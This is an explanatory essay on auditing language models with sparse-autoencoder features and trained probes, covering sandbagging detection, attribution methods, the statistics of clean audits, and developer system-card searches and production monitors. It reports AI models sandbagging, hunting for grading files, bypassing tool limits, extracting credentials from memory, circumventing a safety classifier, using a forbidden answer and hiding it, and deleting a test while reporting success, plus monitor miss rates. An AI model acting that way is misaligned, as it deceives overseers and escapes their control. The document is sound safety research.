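The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game, when everyone knew the answers. They used a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had used to make both Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features during the tests had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features tended to appear more in the two sandbagging models than in the original Llama. The researchers consider this weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes or holding back.

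The original Llama would have looked suspicious too. Its most active feature during the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", which an auditor could easily have read as a sign of sandbagging, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. The researchers ran the dictionary on only this one honest model, so they can't reliably estimate how often such false leads would occur.

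The researchers also looked at a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Its activity rose more between ordinary chat and the tests in Cedar without the password than in Cedar with it or in the original Llama. But it wasn't among the most active features, so an auditor would have had to know to look for it. Its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming, and the blue team wouldn't have had the password or the original model for comparison. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

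The blue team's best way to confirm a suspicion was to train a model on one correct answer and see whether its scores jumped. Cedar's scores did, so the team caught it. But one harmless model also gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, and the team continued to suspect it. A single hit may therefore not be enough to identify sandbagging, because the follow-up test can also give a false positive.

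Features can produce convincing false leads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small, used 300 prompts in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. One feature's average activation differed between failures and successes by almost three standard deviations. Yet switching the feature off didn't restore the correct answers, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds ranked different features highest. The failures depended on which object the sentence mentioned, and changing that word could shift accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. The feature was apparently responding to that word. An auditor should run checks like these before treating a lead as a finding.

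### Finding features from bad answers

An auditor who has examples of bad behaviour can look for relevant features without relying on labels. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI do this by estimating how much each feature contributed to a bad answer.

They begin with prompts that a model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ its average over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the decoder direction of feature $i$. If the researchers replaced the activity along $\mathbf{d}_i$ with its average value, the bad answer might become less likely. The size of that drop would measure the feature's contribution. But measuring it exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature, and their dictionaries typically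 have 2 million. So they approximate it with

$$c_{i,t}=-(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the bad answer, and the loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The first factor reflects how strongly the direction affects the answer, and the second reflects how far activity along it is from average. The researchers repeat the calculation for a good answer to the same prompt, subtract, average over tokens and prompts, and keep the 100 features with the largest difference.

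The formula uses only the decoder direction, so a feature can score highly on a prompt where the encoder gives it zero activation. This avoids some of the misses that absorption and competition cause, but a high score doesn't imply that the feature would have raised an alarm.

One test used 35 pairs of answers to apply the method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Another used 148 pairs to apply it to a model that sometimes validates users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both tests, more of the selected features could steer behaviour in the expected direction than among the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

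Steering with the same feature had the largest effect of any feature tested in both cases, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the feature's top examples as long political argument about policy, ideology and similar subjects, so an auditor searching the labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would not have found it. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature only after seeing what steering did and which words lay closest to its direction.

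An auditor can use the method only after someone has collected the bad answers. It helps explain a tendency the auditor has already seen, and the resulting features may then suggest where else to look. It also doesn't produce ready-made detectors. The good and bad answers follow the same prompt, so the feature's activity on that prompt is identical for both, and a monitor can't use it to predict which answer will follow.

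Other contrastive methods for finding features also need examples. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the planted objectives include promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The features that differ most between transcripts with and without the objective have top examples that mention the dessert by name. Suppressing such features removed the promotion, so their link to it was not a coincidence. But an auditor who had those transcripts could have found the name by reading them.

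### What a clean audit is worth

A confirmed hit shows that a model has a tendency, even if the feature that led to it has low recall. It doesn't show how often the model acts on the tendency, because estimating that from hits requires knowing how many cases the feature missed. An audit with no confirmed hits is harder to interpret.

Let $n$ be the number of conversations in the audit, $q$ the share of them in which a model with the tendency would show it, and $r$ the recall of the features for that behaviour. If detections are independent, the formula for repeated chances gives a probability of $(1-qr)^n$ that the audit finds nothing. But the features may also be completely blind to this particular form of the behaviour. Let $b$ be the probability of that. Finding nothing then changes the odds that the model has the tendency to

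$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\big[\,b+(1-b)(1-qr)^n\,\big]$$

This assumes that the auditor confirms every real hit and rejects every false one. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the tendency, $q$ is 1 in 1,000, $r$ is 0.3, and the audit covers 10,000 conversations. If the auditor is certain that the features aren't blind, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.6%. If there is an even chance that they are blind, the probability falls only to 5.5%, and checking more conversations would never bring it below about 5.3%. The auditor can do better only by measuring recall, which means testing the features on known examples of the behaviour.

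The formula also shows why the choice of prompts matters. If a model flatters only Anthropic researchers, $q$ is zero on prompts that don't mention one. The bracket then equals 1, so a clean result doesn't change the odds.

We can also measure the recall of the whole audit instead of its parts. If a procedure finds the hidden behaviour in a share $s$ of runs on models known to have one, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that a model has one by $1-s$. Taking AuditBench's success rates at face value, and supposing that an auditor could check all ten guesses, a clean result from chat alone would reduce a 10% probability of hidden behaviour to 6.7%, and a clean result from the best tool would reduce it to 4.5%. Both reductions are small, so a clean audit is less reassuring than it might sound. The SAE tool would do about as well as chat alone.

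Even these figures overstate how far a clean result can be trusted, because every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour and the agent knows it. The benchmark also can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly confirm a guess about a normal model. The sandbagging game did include harmless models, and the blue team at first suspected all of them.

### Planted behaviours may be easier to find

Recall measured on planted behaviours may overestimate recall on behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. One reason is that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. In an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated chat. This biased the models' activity towards the secret, and they found it made methods that read internal activity "unrealistically effective" on the hidden word. Those methods worked less well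 after they added ten times as much unrelated chat. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that concerns that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than those trained into AuditBench's models on purpose.

How researchers plant the behaviour matters too. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, with the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from conversations, with the stronger training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar gap for a method that compares a model with its version before training. The method achieved large gains on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the others.

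Features are likely to work especially well when a behaviour is planted by training on documents, because the documents describe the behaviour in words and feature labels come from text that describes things. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own opposition to AI regulation may well activate features about AI regulation even on generic prompts, while a model that learned the same bias from many small rewards might not. Researchers also tend to plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence, and a dictionary is more likely to have a recognisable feature for those than for a tendency nobody has named.

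Tests on planted behaviours could also underestimate recall. The dictionaries used on AuditBench and in the sandbagging game came from the original Llama, so they may lack directions that later training created. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Cedar and Oak may have learned to underperform by reflex, without representing themselves as holding back. A model that sandbagged deliberately might activate more features that reveal it. Still, the evidence about how the behaviours were planted gives more reason to expect an overestimate of recall than an underestimate.

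A better test would use concealment that the auditors didn't create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to conceal facts they have learned about some politically sensitive topics. The most effective ways to elicit the facts were writing the start of the model's reply, showing it examples of honest answers, and training it for honesty. Probes on the model's activations detected lies about as well as a language model that classified the answers, and took less compute. Because the truth about these topics is available elsewhere, researchers could collect the false answers, run a dictionary on them and count how many activate a feature that an auditor would recognise as a lead.

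## Use in release assessments and in production

Two companies have published accounts of using features beyond experiments with planted behaviours. Anthropic has used them to examine new models before release, and the Japanese technology company Rakuten has put a feature-based classifier into a product.

### A search of training transcripts

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic first used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic "experimented with" SAE features and other methods in the alignment assessment, the part of the card on the model's own harmful tendencies.

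The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a much more systematic search. Anthropic listed concepts including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts, which the researchers used to find matching features. They also added features they had noticed while reading suspicious transcripts.

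During training, the researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. They flagged a transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers dropped clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story that involved it. They filtered the remaining transcripts for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

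This search for unknown problems found some. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a file system for files on how its task would be scored. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired when the model, unable to finish a browser task with the tools it had, opened the application finder and ran shell commands through it. In another episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. The model's solution was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. A search only for deception would probably have missed that episode.

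The threshold determines roughly how many transcripts a feature flags, but not its recall. If the reference set resembles the training transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them. When a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of transcripts, and $p$ is above 1%, the recall of a single feature can be at most

$$r\le\frac{0.01}{p}$$

If the model exploited the scoring in 5% of transcripts, one feature would catch at most a fifth of them. The limit is higher if the behaviour is more common in training than in the reference set, and several features together can catch more. For a behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 transcripts, the threshold permits perfect recall, but at most one flag in 100 would be correct. Claude's filtering is therefore essential, but it may also remove real cases.

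Anthropic reports no recall for any of these features or for the pipeline as a whole. It says that it sometimes fixed training problems found by the search, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. This was sensible because Cundy and Gleave found that training against a detector with low recall can produce a model that evades it. However, problems that the features miss would still go unfixed under this approach.

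Anthropic could estimate recall from material it already has. For a different experiment, its researchers collected real examples of destructive actions from internal sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These included overwriting another developer's work and changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. If the researchers found these examples without using features, they could run the same pipeline on them and count how many it flags.

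### Explaining known incidents

Much of the other feature work in the Mythos Preview card examines incidents the researchers had already found. In one, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature related to security risks and data leaks fired when the model first inspected the running processes, and fired more strongly during the memory scan.

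In another incident, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote this plan, although the text did not mention them. This is some of the best evidence that such features can respond to what a model is doing and not only to words about it. In the hidden-role game, by contrast, features labelled as deception mostly stayed inactive during plain lies.

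However, these observations come from selected cases. The researchers already knew what the model had done when they examined its features, and they don't report how often the secrecy features fire when the model writes an innocent comment. The meaning of an activation is also uncertain. Anthropic used a second tool, the activation verbalizer, which describes a model's activity in words, much like the activation oracles in AuditBench. Its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

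In a controlled experiment on the credentials case, the researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the model searched for credentials less, often because it stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then did the task normally. If natural activations have similar effects, a strong activation could sometimes mean that the model is about to refuse, and an alarm based on it would be false.

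In one case, Anthropic treated a lack of activation as evidence. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search, saw the answer and used it, then widened its stated margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Features related to cheating fired once the answer appeared, but no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the search was an accident.

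The features' inactivity is stronger evidence against intent if their recall is high. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the search was deliberate, and the features rarely fire on innocent searches. Their inactivity lowers the probability of intent from 50% to about 5% if they would fire on 95% of deliberate searches, but only to about 41% if they would fire on 30%. The later activations show that the dictionary can represent cheating in this setting, which makes Anthropic's interpretation more plausible. However, planning to see a forbidden answer may activate different features from having seen one.

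In another transcript, Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from inactive features. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active, but the researchers found no feature that indicated awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that their dictionary was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

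That would be a miss caused by a missing direction, in a model that Anthropic was preparing to release. This is uncertain, because the verbalizer can invent details and the task instructions mentioned a reward. But if a dictionary can lack a feature for awareness of a grader, it may also lack one for deliberately looking for a forbidden answer. The two inferences are compatible only if the dictionary covers one concept better than the other, and Anthropic did not measure its coverage of either.

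To measure how often the model privately regarded a situation as a test, Anthropic used the verbalizer and a direction computed from contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken, and in about 0.3% of turns in 465 internal Claude Code transcripts. These rates also depend on the verbalizer's unknown recall. The two methods agreed only weakly, so the true rates could be quite different.

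Anthropic used the transcript search again for Claude Opus 4.7. In its summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. As with most of the incidents above, these analyses help explain behaviour that people can already see, but they don't establish how many unnoticed reckless actions an internal monitor would catch.

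### A filter for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It worked with Goodfire, the company whose dictionary DeLeeuw and colleagues used for steering. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the resulting system. The article is a vendor's account of its own product, written with Rakuten staff, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests because the customer messages are private.

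The two companies prioritized recall because a missed phone number or address would pass into later processing. A false alarm does less harm here than in most of the earlier examples, since it may only remove a harmless word. The filter also had to be cheap enough to run on every message. The team could not train it on real personal data, so they trained it on synthetic messages and tested it on both synthetic messages and real ones from Rakuten.

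The filter passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the agent. An SAE converts that model's activations into 32,768 features. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, uses these features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The forest learned from labelled examples how to combine many features, so the filter doesn't depend on a single feature labelled "personal data". The filter detects personal data in a user's message, which is a different task from detecting deception by the agent.

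On real messages, the classifier built on features had higher recall than every classifier built on Llama's raw activity, and its performance fell less between synthetic and real data. Most laboratory comparisons favoured raw activity, and Goodfire was surprised by the exception. It offers several possible reasons. The change from training to test data may have been larger than in earlier studies, much of the text was Japanese, and the task was to label single tokens instead of whole prompts. The dictionary was also relatively small, which may have reduced splitting.

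None of these reasons has much direct support yet, but the Japanese text may matter. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, features did better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone. That comparison used different dictionaries and, for Japanese, a different version of Llama, so it can't isolate the effect of language. Features also generally did better when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data.

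As a conventional alternative, the team trained DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, directly on the same task. It matched the features when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of an item was enough. Neither measure is quite right for a filter, since requiring an exact match counts removing one extra harmless word as a failure, while requiring only half counts letting half of an address through as a success. The share of personal data that the filter removes would be more informative.

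Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for its classifier, compared with 51% when the same Llama model simply received a prompt asking it to find personal data. Writing $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the 96% is a single $F_1$ score over all items, recall must be at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$, or about 92%, because precision cannot exceed 1. The same limit applies to precision. Goodfire does not specify which test set produced the 96%, so the score may not apply to real messages. A recall of 92% would also miss about one in 13 of the items that should be caught, which could be too many for a company that handles many addresses.

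Goodfire calls the deployment the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a safeguard for a language model. It argues that features are worth using despite DeBERTa's results because a company can train one dictionary and cheaply add more classifiers, and because people can inspect which features a classifier uses. Goodfire's initial checks suggested that these features were easy to interpret, but it did not publish those checks. It also gives no error rates for the filter in production.

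### Trained probes and their error rates

Google's monitoring of Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks uses trained probes on raw activity. Kramár and colleagues say that their research informed the probes that Google has deployed. Their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic, but they are unusually detailed. The probe they selected for most of their experiments uses a small neural network to process the activity at each token, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests:

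| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
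| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Its average recall over the five kinds of attack is about 83%, but its recall on attacks rewritten as stories is below 58%. The researchers made these by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each attack into a narrative, and used an automatic rater to check that the model's response to the new prompt was harmful. Recall on these attacks may be the most relevant result for an operator, because the model's own refusals failed to stop them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

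The paper's overall error for this probe is only 2.6%, an average in which the team gave ordinary false alarms tenfold weight. That average is reasonable for choosing between probes, but someone who read it as a miss rate would badly overestimate how much protection the probe gives.

How a monitor combines scores across tokens affects both missed attacks and false alarms. One probe that takes the highest score from any token missed none of the attacks in very long prompts, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary prompts of that length, and another flagged 82%. The researchers had set the thresholds on data without very long prompts, and a prompt of nearly a million tokens offers many more chances for a high score. Anthropic's transcript search also uses the highest activation, so it could have the same problem if the reference transcripts are much shorter than the ones it checks.

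Training on labelled examples can prevent some misses. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts when the researchers trained it only on shorter ones. When they also trained it on long prompts, it missed 1.3%. The model's activity already contained the information needed to detect these attacks, but the probe needed suitable examples to learn to use it. Adding long prompts made training cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for designs that work on long prompts without being trained on them.

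The rates for Gemini and Rakuten do not show which approach is better. A phone number is usually recognizable from its format, while a request for attack code may differ from a defender's request only in its purpose. Rakuten also counts individual pieces of data, while Google counts whole prompts.

Developers sometimes describe the trade-off between misses and false alarms without giving the rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards while it works to lower its classifiers' false-positive rate. The company is accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses, but the summary gives neither rate.

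None of these accounts describes a developer relying on a single labelled feature as an alarm on live traffic. The closest case is Anthropic's search of training transcripts, where one strongly active feature is enough to raise a flag, but Claude and human reviewers then decide whether the flag matters. Developers could be using such alarms without reporting them, since publishing a monitor's details can help people evade it.
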